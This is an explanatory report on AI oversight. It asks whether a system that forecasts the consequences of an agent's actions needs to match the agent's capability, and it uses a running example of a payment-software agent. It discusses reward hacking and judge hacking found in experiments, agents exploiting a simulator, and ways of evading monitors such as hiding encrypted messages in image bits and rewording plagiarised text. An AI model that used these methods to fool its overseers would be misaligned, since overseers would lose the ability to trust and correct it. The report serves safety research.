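# Must an AI that forecasts consequences be as capable as the AI it judges?

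## What the forecaster does and what "as capable" could mean

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages or running programs, with little human direction between steps. One way to keep an agent in check is to have a second AI system forecast the consequences of a proposed action, and to use the forecast to decide whether the action goes ahead. Researchers call the second system a guardrail, an overseer, a predictor or a world model; this report uses "forecaster" for all of them.

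An agent that predicts the effects of its actions better than the forecaster does may find harmful actions that the forecaster approves. A natural remedy is to make the forecaster at least as capable as the agent. That is expensive, and the developer would have to trust two powerful systems instead of one, so it matters whether the remedy is necessary and whether it would work.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to maintain its payment software. Some card charges time out because the bank's reply never arrives, and the shop loses the sale. The agent proposes resending any charge that times out. This will recover sales, but it may also charge some customers twice, because the bank may have approved the first charge even though its reply never arrived.

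### From a proposed action to a number

The agent proposes an action a in a context x, which here includes the existing code, the recent logs and the shop's instructions. The forecaster returns a number. Often the number is P(H | x, a), the probability that some harm H follows if the agent takes action a in context x. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, show how to build it up from the possible outcomes s′:

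P(H | x, a) = Σ P(s′ | x, a) × P(H | s′)

A world model supplies P(s′ | x, a), the chance of each outcome. It is an internal model of how an environment changes, which lets a system predict the results of an action without taking it. *SeerGuard* (2026), a safety framework for agents that operate mobile phones, uses one. A safety specification, which sets out what people find unacceptable, supplies P(H | s′), the chance that a given outcome counts as harm. A separate check then compares the total chance of harm with a limit.

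Suppose the forecaster gives the retry rule a 97 per cent chance of working as intended, a 2 per cent chance of double charging and a 1 per cent chance of bringing down the checkout page. If the shop counts both failures as harm, P(H | x, a) is 3 per cent. A shop that tolerates at most a 1 per cent chance of harm would block the change.

Alternatively, the forecaster returns an expected value, E[U(a)], which is the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes. If a working retry rule brings in £5,000, double charging costs £200,000 and an outage costs £50,000, the expected value is £4,850 − £4,000 − £500, or £350. The shop would therefore make the change, although the harm limit rules it out on the same probabilities. The expected value is also more sensitive to errors in those probabilities. If the true chance of double charging is 3 per cent rather than 2, it drops to a loss of £1,700,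 while the decision under the harm limit doesn't change.

Refusing the change also has consequences, because the timeouts continue. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits how far an output may raise the probability of harm above what the forecaster expects if the system withholds it. A conditional probability of harm loses its meaning when the forecaster treats the premise as practically impossible, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests rejecting such queries, especially where harm could result.

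### Veto or reward

The shop can use the number as a veto and run a change only if its forecast passes. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a very similar case. An agent proposes a software patch, and the forecaster estimates the chances that the patch will repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce another weakness. The surrounding software compares those estimates with limits fixed in advance. If the patch fails the test, the software can trigger further checks, send the decision to a person or fall back on a safe alternative.

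Meta already screens changes to its own code in roughly this way. Its Diff Risk Score model predicts how likely each change is to cause a production incident. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain how the company combines this score with other checks to decide which changes can go live without a human reviewer. AI-generated changes from approved sources qualify if they are in the safer half of all changes, while changes from other automated sources must be in the safest fifth. In one illustrative setting, the model flags 10 per cent of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. Changes that went through this automated review caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, but Meta had selected them for low risk, so that figure is little evidence of how well the model forecasts dangerous changes.

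Whoever proposed a refused action can usually try again. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), by engineers at Meta, says that a developer whose change is blocked by the score during a code freeze can rework it until the score falls, wait for the freeze to end, or ask a manager for an exception. An agent can rework and resubmit far faster than a developer, and each attempt is another chance for a mistaken forecast to let a harmful change through.

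Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested how much the veto matters. In one condition, the agent could consult a forecast and then do as it liked. In another, every eligible action had to pass a check, and a blocked agent had to propose a new action to be checked again. On digital office tasks, advice lowered the safety score of an agent built on the model Qwen3.5-27B from 76.8 to 73.4 out of 100, while the veto raised it to 85.1. Averaged over the models, however, the veto used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as running with no forecast, and some agents completed less of their work. Safety scores are also misleading on their own. With deliberately inverted forecasts, the same agent scored 90.1 on safety but 13.7 on task completion, presumably because an agent that does very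 little has few chances to break a rule.

The shop, or the company that built its agent, can also use the number as a reward in training. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward: the agent acts, receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Ordinarily the agent learns to maximise the present reward plus all later ones,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

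where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a method from Google DeepMind, drop the later terms and put a forecast in their place. The agent receives the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, and the overseer must not base that estimate on what the action actually led to. The agent that proposed the retry rule would get its score at the moment of proposing it, and not when the complaints came in.

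A veto that wrongly passes a change lets one bad change into the payment software, whereas a mistaken reward in training teaches the agent to propose more changes like it. But training allows more time for judging each change, because a veto must be decided before the change can run. Farquhar and colleagues note that a training reward could come from prediction markets or even entire research projects.

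### Why not wait for the results

The alternative to forecasting is to act and see what happens, but for many actions the result comes too late. A customer the shop has charged twice may not notice until the end of the month, and the bank's dispute notice arrives even later. A customer who loses a few pence to a rounding error may never notice.

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) report an instance of this with an agent that operates a computer. While setting up a software project, the agent may upgrade the machine's main copy of Python, the programming language. The project then runs, but the package managers and system services that depended on the old version break, and repairing them can require reinstalling the whole system. The upgrade looks harmless if one checks only the machine's present state.

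Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that nobody can train an agent by waiting forty years to learn whether each decision turned out well. He saw no real alternative to a reward that reflects the overseer's expectations about long-term effects. The overseer then has to predict what will happen and judge how good it would be. It may look at short-term results first. For example, the shop could try the retry rule on a small share of its traffic for a day and give the logs to the forecaster. Christiano accepted that, under this approach, the competence of the reward limits the competence of the learner.

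That limit first of all makes the agent less useful, because an agent whose reward depends on the forecaster's approval has no reason to learn good plans that the forecaster cannot appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would have marked it down. The case for equal capability depends mostly on a separate question, which is whether a weaker forecaster also rates harmful plans too highly.

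### Calibration and blind spots

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. If it gives each of a large group of changes a 3 per cent chance of harm, about 3 in 100 of them do harm. A calibrated forecaster can still have a blind spot, meaning a set of actions whose consequences it rates as much better than they are. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 software changes a 1 per cent chance of harm, and ten of them do harm. Its calibration is perfect, but if all ten changed how the software rounds foreign currencies, it has a blind spot for currency work. An agent that turns to such work will cause harm far more often than 1 per cent of the time, and the forecaster's overall record would not have revealed the risk.

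Plain accuracy can hide the same defect. Zhao and colleagues ran seven forecasting models on recorded agent runs and found that models could keep a fairly high accuracy while missing many of the risky actions, because safe actions were much more common. Several models also caught a markedly smaller share of the risks when they had to look past the current action to later ones, even where their accuracy hardly changed. When a forecaster judges an agent, the share of harmful actions it catches is therefore more informative than the share of all actions it labels correctly, though that share holds only for the kinds of action tested.

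### Four senses of "as capable"

Capability can mean general ability, which is how well a system does over a wide range of tasks. It can mean knowledge of the domain, in this case payment software and the shop's own systems. It can mean the computation that goes into a single decision. And it can mean access to what the agent has observed and to the reasoning behind its proposal. A forecaster can be ahead of the agent on some of these and behind on others, as the shop's might be:

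| Sense of "capable" | The shop's agent | The shop's forecaster | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | A leading general-purpose model | A much smaller model | Agent |
| Knowledge of the domain | Broad knowledge of payment systems | Training on ten years of the shop's incidents | Forecaster |
| Computation per decision | Two minutes to write the change | An hour to assess it | Forecaster |
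| Access | All the code, its test results, its own reasoning | Only the lines that differ | Agent |

This forecaster may well catch the double charging, because the shop's records contain a similar accident. It will miss that the agent switched off a duplicate-payment check in another program several steps earlier, because the lines it is given don't include that check. A stronger general model given the same lines would miss it too.

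There is some evidence that knowledge of the domain can make up for general ability. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, a general-purpose language model that Meta had fine-tuned for the task caught 0.61 to 0.85 times as many incident-causing changes as logistic regression, a simple statistical method. This comparison is weak evidence, because that model is small by today's standards and Meta now describes the Diff Risk Score as running on a fine-tuned version of Llama, its large language model. More recently, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on about 1,400 sample forecasts from larger models. When it forecast for an agent built on GPT-4o, the agent stayed within its safety policies about as often as it did with forecasts from DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model. But the training samples came from the same benchmark as the test, so the result doesn't show how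 well such a forecaster would do when an agent tried something new.

The same model can use different amounts of computation. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the forecaster can answer a query directly, or it can first generate several candidate explanations and average its forecasts over them, which takes longer but should give more coherent answers. Access to information can also vary independently. The forecaster in *SafePred* receives the state of the screen, the task, the current plan, the safety policies and at most the last seven steps, so a long-running agent may have seen much that its forecaster has not. Christiano uses the term "informed oversight" for the problem of judging an action using everything the agent knows about it.

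### Three possible answers

The forecaster may need to be as capable as the agent. On this view, wherever the agent foresees more than the forecaster, some harmful actions will look safe to the forecaster, and an agent that is capable or trained for long enough will come across them. The shop would then have to match its forecaster to its agent and upgrade the two together.

Equal capability may not be enough. Two systems of equal general ability can still know different things about a particular change, because one of them wrote it. The shop could use a second copy of the agent's model as the forecaster and still not learn about the missing duplicate check.

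A forecaster less capable than the agent may be enough. Telling whether a retry rule will charge customers twice may be much easier than designing a payment system. And if the forecaster blocks every change it cannot assess, it does not have to understand everything the agent can think of, although the shop will then lose some good changes.

These answers conflict only if "capable" means the same thing in each. A forecaster might need far less general ability than the agent but still need all the information the agent had.

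## How an agent that foresees more can exploit a forecaster's errors

Every forecaster makes mistakes, and an agent proposes the actions it expects to score well. Some actions score well because they are good and others because the forecaster has misjudged them, but the forecast looks the same in both cases. An agent that predicts consequences better than the forecaster can tell these cases apart, so it can choose harmful actions that will still score well.

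Suppose the shop rewards its agent for recovered sales. The agent can foresee that removing the duplicate-payment check would raise that figure, because some customers would pay twice and the second payment would count as a recovered sale. It can also foresee that the forecaster will approve the change, because the forecaster has no information about what the check does. The forecaster's good record on other changes therefore offers little protection against this one.

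If the shop's forecaster foresaw everything the agent foresees, it would still make mistakes, but the agent could no longer spot them and choose its actions to exploit them. This is the best reason for wanting parity, meaning a forecaster at least as capable as the agent.

### Random choice, search and knowledge

The damage an error does depends on how the agent chooses its actions. Suppose a forecaster misses the harm in 1 of every 10,000 actions and judges the rest correctly. Suppose also that it predicts better outcomes for the actions it misjudges than for any others.

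An agent that draws one action at random hits a missed harm with probability 0.0001. An agent that draws 10,000 actions and takes the one with the best forecast will hit a missed harm if there is at least one among them. Each draw avoids the missed harms with probability 0.9999, so all 10,000 avoid them with probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent. The chance of a hit is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63 per cent

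An agent that knows which harms the forecaster misses can cause one at any time without searching for it. The right-hand column below shows the results of the same calculation for a forecaster that is a hundred times more accurate.

| How the agent chooses | Forecaster misses 1 in 10,000 | Forecaster misses 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One action at random | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Best forecast among 10,000 actions | 63% | 1% |
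| Knows where the misses are | Whenever it wants | Whenever it wants |

A more accurate forecaster protects the shop from an agent that searches through actions, but the risk returns to 63 per cent once the agent searches a hundred times as many. The added accuracy doesn't help if the agent already knows which harms the forecaster misses and can still cause at least one of them.

The 63 per cent figure assumes that a change whose harm the forecaster misses will get the highest score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical study of faulty rewards, gives a more exact condition, which is that maximising a score can go wrong if a bad output scores higher than the output that is actually best. If the forecaster rates a harmful change as average, an agent that takes the highest-scoring of 10,000 changes will almost never pick it. The error can still slow training, because the agent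 may keep producing the bad output for a while before it finds a better one. But there is some reason to expect changes with missed harms to score well, because a harmful shortcut often brings a benefit that the forecaster can see. Removing the duplicate check, for example, speeds up payments and raises takings, and a forecaster that overlooks the double charges will count only those gains.

An agent can also learn to exploit a forecaster's error without predicting the harm, because reinforcement learning searches for actions that score well. A forecaster that foresees as much as the agent therefore removes the danger of the agent knowingly exploiting its errors, but search could still find them.

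Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy make a similar argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) about agents that pursue a fixed objective which fails to capture what people want. They prove that, under certain conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe and extraordinary competence leads to catastrophe. A flawed forecast that an agent tries to maximise is plausibly an objective of this kind. They also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes, even if the objective remains imperfect. For the shop, this would mean keeping its current forecaster and using a less capable agent.

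### When a weak forecast is good enough

A harm that the forecaster misses entirely is an extreme kind of error. Suppose instead that every forecast is somewhat too high or too low, at random. Measure the true value of each action and its forecast in standard deviations from their averages, assume that both follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and let ρ be the correlation between them. If the agent draws N actions and takes the one with the best forecast, then

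expected true value = ρ × E[max of N]

where E[max of N] is the average height of the largest of N draws from a bell curve. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give a short proof. One can write the true value as ρ times the forecast plus an independent random remainder. The agent chooses by forecast alone, so for the chosen action the remainder is as likely to be positive as negative and averages zero. What is left is ρ times the best forecast.

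The best of 100 actions is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations better than the mean. A perfect forecaster (ρ = 1) finds that action, while a forecaster with ρ = 0.5 finds one that is on average about 1.25 standard deviations better than the mean. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates, Reddy M and Karmakar found that a forecaster with ρ = 0.5 achieved 50.2 per cent of the perfect forecaster's gain. The weaker forecaster can catch up by considering more candidates, but the number it needs rises quickly. A forecaster with ρ = 0.5 needs between 500 and 600 candidates to match a perfect forecaster's choice from 10.

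The forecast of the chosen action will be too optimistic, because the agent has partly selected for luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive by how much. If the forecast equals the true value plus independent noise, the real share of any forecast improvement is

Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise))

When the noise varies as much as the value does, a change forecast to earn £1,000 more than the average change will, on average, earn only £500 more. The shop is still better off than if it had picked at random, and further search never makes it worse off on average. If all forecast errors were like this, there would be little reason to insist that the forecaster be as capable as the AI it judges.

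Ordinary preference judgments seem to come fairly close to this case. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers a model with 70 billion parameters would prefer. They then selected answers by the small models' scores. The improvement, as rated by the large model, grew roughly as

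√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons that the small model had learned from and K measures how hard the selection pushes away from the original answers. The formula fitted the results very well (R² of 97 to 99 per cent), and it comes from a theory in which optimising a reward amounts to choosing among draws from a bell curve on noisy information.

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds log M, more search brings no further improvement and risks exploiting the small model's errors, so a developer can match the amount of search to what the forecaster has learned. Raising the limit is much harder, because under the formula, taken literally, doubling the improvement requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. A developer who wants to use a very strong search safely would therefore soon need more data than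 anyone can collect. The study also measured improvement by another model's preferences, so its results don't cover rare harms that the large model would miss as well.

### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare if errors follow a bell curve. Extreme values are much more common in many real distributions, such as those of insurance losses and city sizes. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous rather than because both are fairly large.

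In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat an output's score as its true value plus an error, and ask how good outputs are on average when their scores exceed a threshold. If the error has light tails and is independent of a true value that has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has heavy tails and the true value has sufficiently lighter ones, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value to that of unselected outputs, because almost every output above a very high threshold got there through a huge error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" means that selection achieves nothing, not that the selected outputs do harm.

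Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. This safeguard also fails when scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can then raise its average score by any amount while keeping the distance close to zero, because it only has to produce greatly overrated outputs on rare occasions. For example, an output that scores 1,000,000 and appears once in 10,000 times adds 100 to the average.

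Kwa and colleagues found little sign of such tails in the two reward models they examined. A reward model is a language model trained to predict which outputs people prefer, and developers use its score as the reward in training. The scores of tens of thousands of random or model-written texts mostly followed something like a bell curve, and an automated search for texts with very high scores found only modest scores. These models were small by current standards, however, and the researchers warn that later sources of reward could have heavier tails.

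They also think the independence assumption probably fails in practice, and it clearly fails for missed harms. If a change that charges customers twice costs the shop £200,000 and the forecaster expects it to bring in £5,000, the error is £205,000. If the harm were twice as bad, the error would be almost twice as large. Selection can then leave the shop worse off than picking at random, which the results for independent errors rule out. The shop would also probably not detect the problem by measuring the correlation ρ. If one change in 10,000 is of this kind, nine out of ten tests on 1,000 changes will include none of them, and the measured ρ will be reassuring.

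Reddy M and Karmakar report that ρ can be a very poor guide to how much of the possible gain a forecaster keeps. In one test, a forecaster with a measured correlation of about 0.5 kept only 32 per cent of the gain at 4,096 candidates. In another, language models with a correlation of about 0.12 kept 74 per cent at 32 candidates, because they ranked the very best answers well.

In a small test case, selecting from more candidates eventually made the choices worse. The task was to find a hidden four-step arithmetic program, and a candidate's true score was the share of eight test inputs on which it gave the right output. The forecaster was a simple statistical model that scored each program by the steps it contained, without running it. As the number of candidates grew, the true score of the forecaster's choices peaked near 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10 at 2,048. Choosing by running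 the programs reached 0.83. In a larger version of the task, the true score of the forecaster's choices levelled off instead of falling, so whether heavy selection does harm or just stops helping depends on the task.

The same paper compared selection with deliberate deception. A language model prompted to write programs that would win undeserved approval from a judge, another language model, failed to raise the judge's scores. But picking the judge's favourites from programs not written to deceive it produced a gap of 0.53 between the judge's score and the result of running the code. In that experiment, search was the greater danger and knowledge added nothing. The experiment cannot rule out the case that worries supporters of parity, though, because a prompted model is a weak stand-in for an agent that training has made good at deception.

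### Strategies that the forecaster would not recognise

In the example of the duplicate check, the forecaster could have seen the problem if someone had pointed it out. A more radical argument for parity concerns actions that the forecaster would misjudge even with a full description. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable in a domain if we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that the program will not knock the board over.

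The entry, on the explanatory website Arbital, illustrates the idea with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. This alone is no great obstacle to a forecaster, because it receives the agent's proposal and has to predict only the result.

*Strong* uncontainability does threaten the forecaster. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it has strategies whose success we would not predict, even when shown them, without further background knowledge. The related entry *strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone from the tenth century judging ways to cool a house. They would understand a proposal to lead a stream through the living room. Shown the exact plans of an air conditioner, they would not expect it to cool anything, because it depends on facts about pressure, temperature and electricity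 that they don't know.

A tenth-century forecaster would therefore predict that the air conditioner does nothing. If the forecaster can only veto actions it predicts will cause harm, it would allow the air conditioner, and it would also allow a machine that poisons the household by a mechanism unknown in the tenth century. If the forecast serves as a reward, an action that seems to do nothing gets no reward, so training gives the agent no reason to propose it. The dangerous action in that case has an obvious benefit and a harmful effect that the forecaster cannot understand. It would help if the forecaster were as capable as the agent, including in the relevant knowledge, or if it rejected any action it could not explain.

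How often such strategies exist depends on the domain. In noughts and crosses there are none, since a person who knows the basic strategy can always force a draw against a perfect player. The entry on strong uncontainability says we can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because we know the rules of chemistry and where they come from. We can be much less confident about human psychology, which is complicated, poorly understood and has often surprised us. On this reasoning, the shop's forecaster is more likely to correctly forecast the effects of a database change than those of a message the agent wants to send to customers. The argument is about what is possible, and it doesn't estimate how far ahead an agent must be before such strategies become common.

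Arbital adds that an agent can surprise us without being more capable than we are. It may be searching a part of a rich domain that people handle badly. Most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description.

### A small controller and a large simulator

In an early example, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to imitate a scene from the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. This network was the forecaster. It learned from 10,000 games of random play to predict the next moment of the game and whether the player would die. A much smaller network, the controller, learned to play entirely inside the simulation, and the researchers then put it into the real game. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100.

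A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the simulator adds to its predictions. The average scores were:

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller learned to survive almost indefinitely in the simulator but did no better in the real game than random play, which scored 210. It did not have to search for the simulator's error, because at that setting the simulated monsters never fired, whatever it did. But in their first experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber also saw the controller actively exploit the simulator by moving in ways that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as playing the model instead of the game.

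The controller had 1,088 parameters, and the part of the simulator that predicted the game had about 1.7 million, so the forecaster was about 1,500 times larger than the agent that exploited it. The controller made up for its size with many attempts and with access to the simulator's internal state, which, according to the paper, allowed it to manipulate that state directly. An agent can therefore exploit a much larger forecaster through search. Because a controller this small understands very little, the experiment does not test what happens when an agent understands the forecaster's errors.

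Raising the temperature from 0.10 to 1.15 increased the real score more than fivefold without enlarging the simulator, because the added randomness made the simulator's errors harder for the agent to exploit. This is encouraging for weaker forecasters, but scores varied widely from game to game, with a standard deviation of 556 at the best setting. The best setting was also known only from playing the real game, and someone who wants to prevent a harm from happening even once can't run that kind of test.

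### What happens when the forecaster or the agent grows

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of size using reward models. A reward model predicts a verdict on an answer, not the consequences of an action, so this is indirect evidence about forecasters. Because human verdicts are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its verdicts to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones and recorded how the large one rated the results.

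The large model's rating rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's rating kept rising. When the method was to generate n answers and keep the one with the best score, the large model's rating followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The rating peaks at d = α/2β. Beyond d = α/β, the optimised answers are worse than the original ones. Independent bell-curve noise would only have slowed the rise, so there must be other errors at work. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any that the smaller model had seen in training. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

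As the reward model grew, β fell smoothly, so a larger forecaster withstood more optimisation. The size of the agent mattered much less. Gao and colleagues trained agents with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a reward model with 12 million, making the agents 100 and 500 times larger than the reward model. The larger agent gained less because it started from better answers, but its true rating peaked at almost the same distance, and the reward model overrated it by almost the same amount. The results were similar with a reward model of 3 billion parameters.

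These results are a good argument for strong forecasters, but they do little to show that a forecaster must be as capable as the agent, because making the gap between them five times wider did not make the exploitation worse. The results also cover only two sizes of agent, and Gao and colleagues state that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

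*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. It trained agents of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions against the same weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. The judge credited each answer for meeting certain criteria, and a panel of three much stronger models then checked those credits. The larger agents gave better answers, but the proportion of newly won credits that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three agent sizes.

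*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tried to separate the effect of the judge's strength from the effect of its lead over the agent. The agents, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, solved school mathematics problems, and the judges read each solution without seeing the correct answer. As training went on, the judges accepted more of the agents' answers, but the agents' accuracy on problems outside the training set hardly improved in any of the 12 pairings and fell in several. Even the best judge, with 7 billion parameters, accepted a solution that was correct up to its last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. When the smaller agent was trained against that judge, the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 16 to 47 per cent, although the judge was about 15 times its size. With the other judges, the share ended between 76 and 99 per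 cent.

Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less deeply (a correlation of −0.69). A judge's lead over the agent predicted this only weakly (−0.30, with a margin of error that includes zero), and in one planned comparison, the judge with the greater lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner. Wang points out that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the agents, as supporters of parity recommend, so the experiment provides little evidence about the smaller judges they worry about.

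A more capable agent can also have less need to exploit anything. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a set of visible tests, then ran hidden tests on the finished software. Weak and strong models both passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger models did much better on the hidden ones because they had more often built what the specification required. Even the strongest did worse on the hidden tests than on the visible tests. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still exploited the reward in 11.9 per cent of cases with clean training data and the better of two reward designs.

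*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that comparisons between different models cannot establish that size is the cause, because the models also differ in training, prompting and architecture. It cites a closer comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which is the same model after reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of tool use, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. The two are the same size, so the difference presumably comes from the extra training, although a single pair of models is weak evidence.

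## Why equal capability is not enough on its own

A forecaster that is a copy of the agent's model can still miss something the agent considered while writing a change. A more capable forecaster can miss it too, because greater capability doesn't give it access to the reasoning that led to the proposal.

This is the problem of informed oversight. In Arbital's *Informed oversight*, the agent produces an output y with a true value U(y), and its reward is the forecaster's estimate of that value, B(y). This works if the estimate is efficient relative to the agent, meaning the agent cannot predict any error in it. The output with the highest reward is then also the best one, as far as the agent can tell. But the agent may be able to predict errors even if the forecaster is smarter.

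### Outputs that are easy to produce and hard to check

In a Sudoku puzzle, the player fills a grid with digits so that no row, column or box contains the same digit twice. Suppose the agent has to output part of a correct solution to a puzzle that has many, so it solves the whole puzzle and outputs some of the cells. The forecaster can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions will differ from the agent's, so it can't use them to check whether the agent's cells belong to any solution.

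Checking that the cells break no rule isn't enough. Take a four-by-four grid that uses the digits 1 to 4. The top row starts 1, 2, 3, and there is a 4 further down in the last column. No digit appears twice in any row, column or box, yet nothing fits in the last cell of the top row. Here the contradiction is one step away, but in a very large grid the forecaster might have to search for longer than it can afford. (Computers solve ordinary nine-by-nine puzzles almost instantly, so the example needs a large grid.)

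Arbital's other main example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers believe that SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits, is one. Suppose a string is valuable if SHA-256 produces it from an input that begins with 111. The agent picks a secret x, puts 111 in front of it and computes the string in a fraction of a second. The forecaster sees 256 bits that look random. A 128-bit secret has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A forecaster that tried a billion billion of them every second would need roughly 10 trillion years to try them all, and one a million times faster would still need 10 million years. Greater ability barely helps the forecaster here, but anyone who knows the secret can check the string at once.

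In the reverse task, a string is valuable only if it does *not* come from a short secret. For example, the shop's agent might choose the key that encrypts stored card numbers. A key that the agent computed from a short secret looks the same as a safe, random key, but an outsider with the same secret could compute it without receiving a message from the agent.

Taylor et al. (2016) describe an agent that draws pictures of cats and could hide messages in them. Each colour value in a digital picture has a lowest-order bit, which changes the colour too little for anyone to notice. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with three colour values each has 3 million of these bits. If the agent encrypts a message with the recipient's public key and stores it in these bits, only someone with the matching private key can read it. To everyone else, the bits look as random as those in a picture with no message.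 A forecaster as capable as the agent but without the private key therefore has to give both pictures the same score.

Taylor et al.'s more realistic example is a system that writes novels. It may be much less intelligent than the person judging it and still get away with plagiarism, by copying a novel and rewording it just enough to defeat a text search. Anyone who put the two books side by side would see the copying. But the system needs only one book to copy from, while comparing its novel with a million others at a minute each would take the judge almost two years. Taylor et al. conclude that a cleverer judge isn't enough, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

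### What the agent can prove

In a comment on the Arbital entry, Christiano pointed out that these cases differ in what the agent can prove. The table applies his distinction to all five cases.

| Task | Short proof that the output is good | Short proof that the output is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a Sudoku solution | The full solution | None in general |
| String computed from a secret | The secret | None |
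| String not computed from a short secret | None | The secret |
| Picture without a hidden message | None | The message and how the agent encrypted it |
| Original novel | None | The novel it copies |

If a short proof of success exists, the forecaster can refuse to reward any output that comes without one. In Sudoku, for example, this gives the agent a good reason to hand over the full solution. The forecaster then needs only 27 checks for an ordinary grid, one for each row, column and box, and it can do them without being as capable as the agent.

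This doesn't work for the random key, the innocent picture or the original novel, because only a dishonest agent has proof to show, and it has every reason to hide it. Christiano added that realistic decisions involve many arguments on both sides, so the difficulty is obtaining the arguments against. For the shop's retry rule, the agent will readily supply the sales figures, but the forecaster also needs to know about the missing duplicate-payment check. The shop could reward another agent for finding faults. That agent might well find the missing check but, like the forecaster, it couldn't recover the secret behind an encryption key.

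Some of these problems have their own remedies. The shop can generate its encryption keys itself and overwrite the lowest-order bits of every picture with random ones. Arbital discusses rewarding the agent for producing its string in a provably random way, but says this probably would not help with very different problems. *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* notes that an agent can choose arbitrarily among the strategies that look good to its judge, and proposes adding a reward for entropy, a measure of randomness. An agent that chose evenly among all the options that looked good would pick a bad one only as often as bad ones occurred among them. That helps if bad options are rare, but it does not help the shop if most of the changes that look good are harmful.

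### Trusting the forecaster over the agent

A more general remedy is to show the forecaster the agent's thought process as well as its output. The forecaster would then have to understand how the agent thinks, though it isn't obvious how much. Christiano proposed an answer in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), which defines a property he calls ascription universality.

The definition compares what the forecaster believes with what the agent believes. We learn what the forecaster believes by asking it. The agent may not answer honestly, so Christiano counts every belief one could reasonably ascribe to it. If a chess program is trying to win, for example, its moves reveal which lines of play it considers lost. An ascription is reasonable if the interpretation doesn't itself do the difficult computation. It would be unreasonable to credit a program that answers "yes" to every question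 with knowing that a difficult theorem is true.

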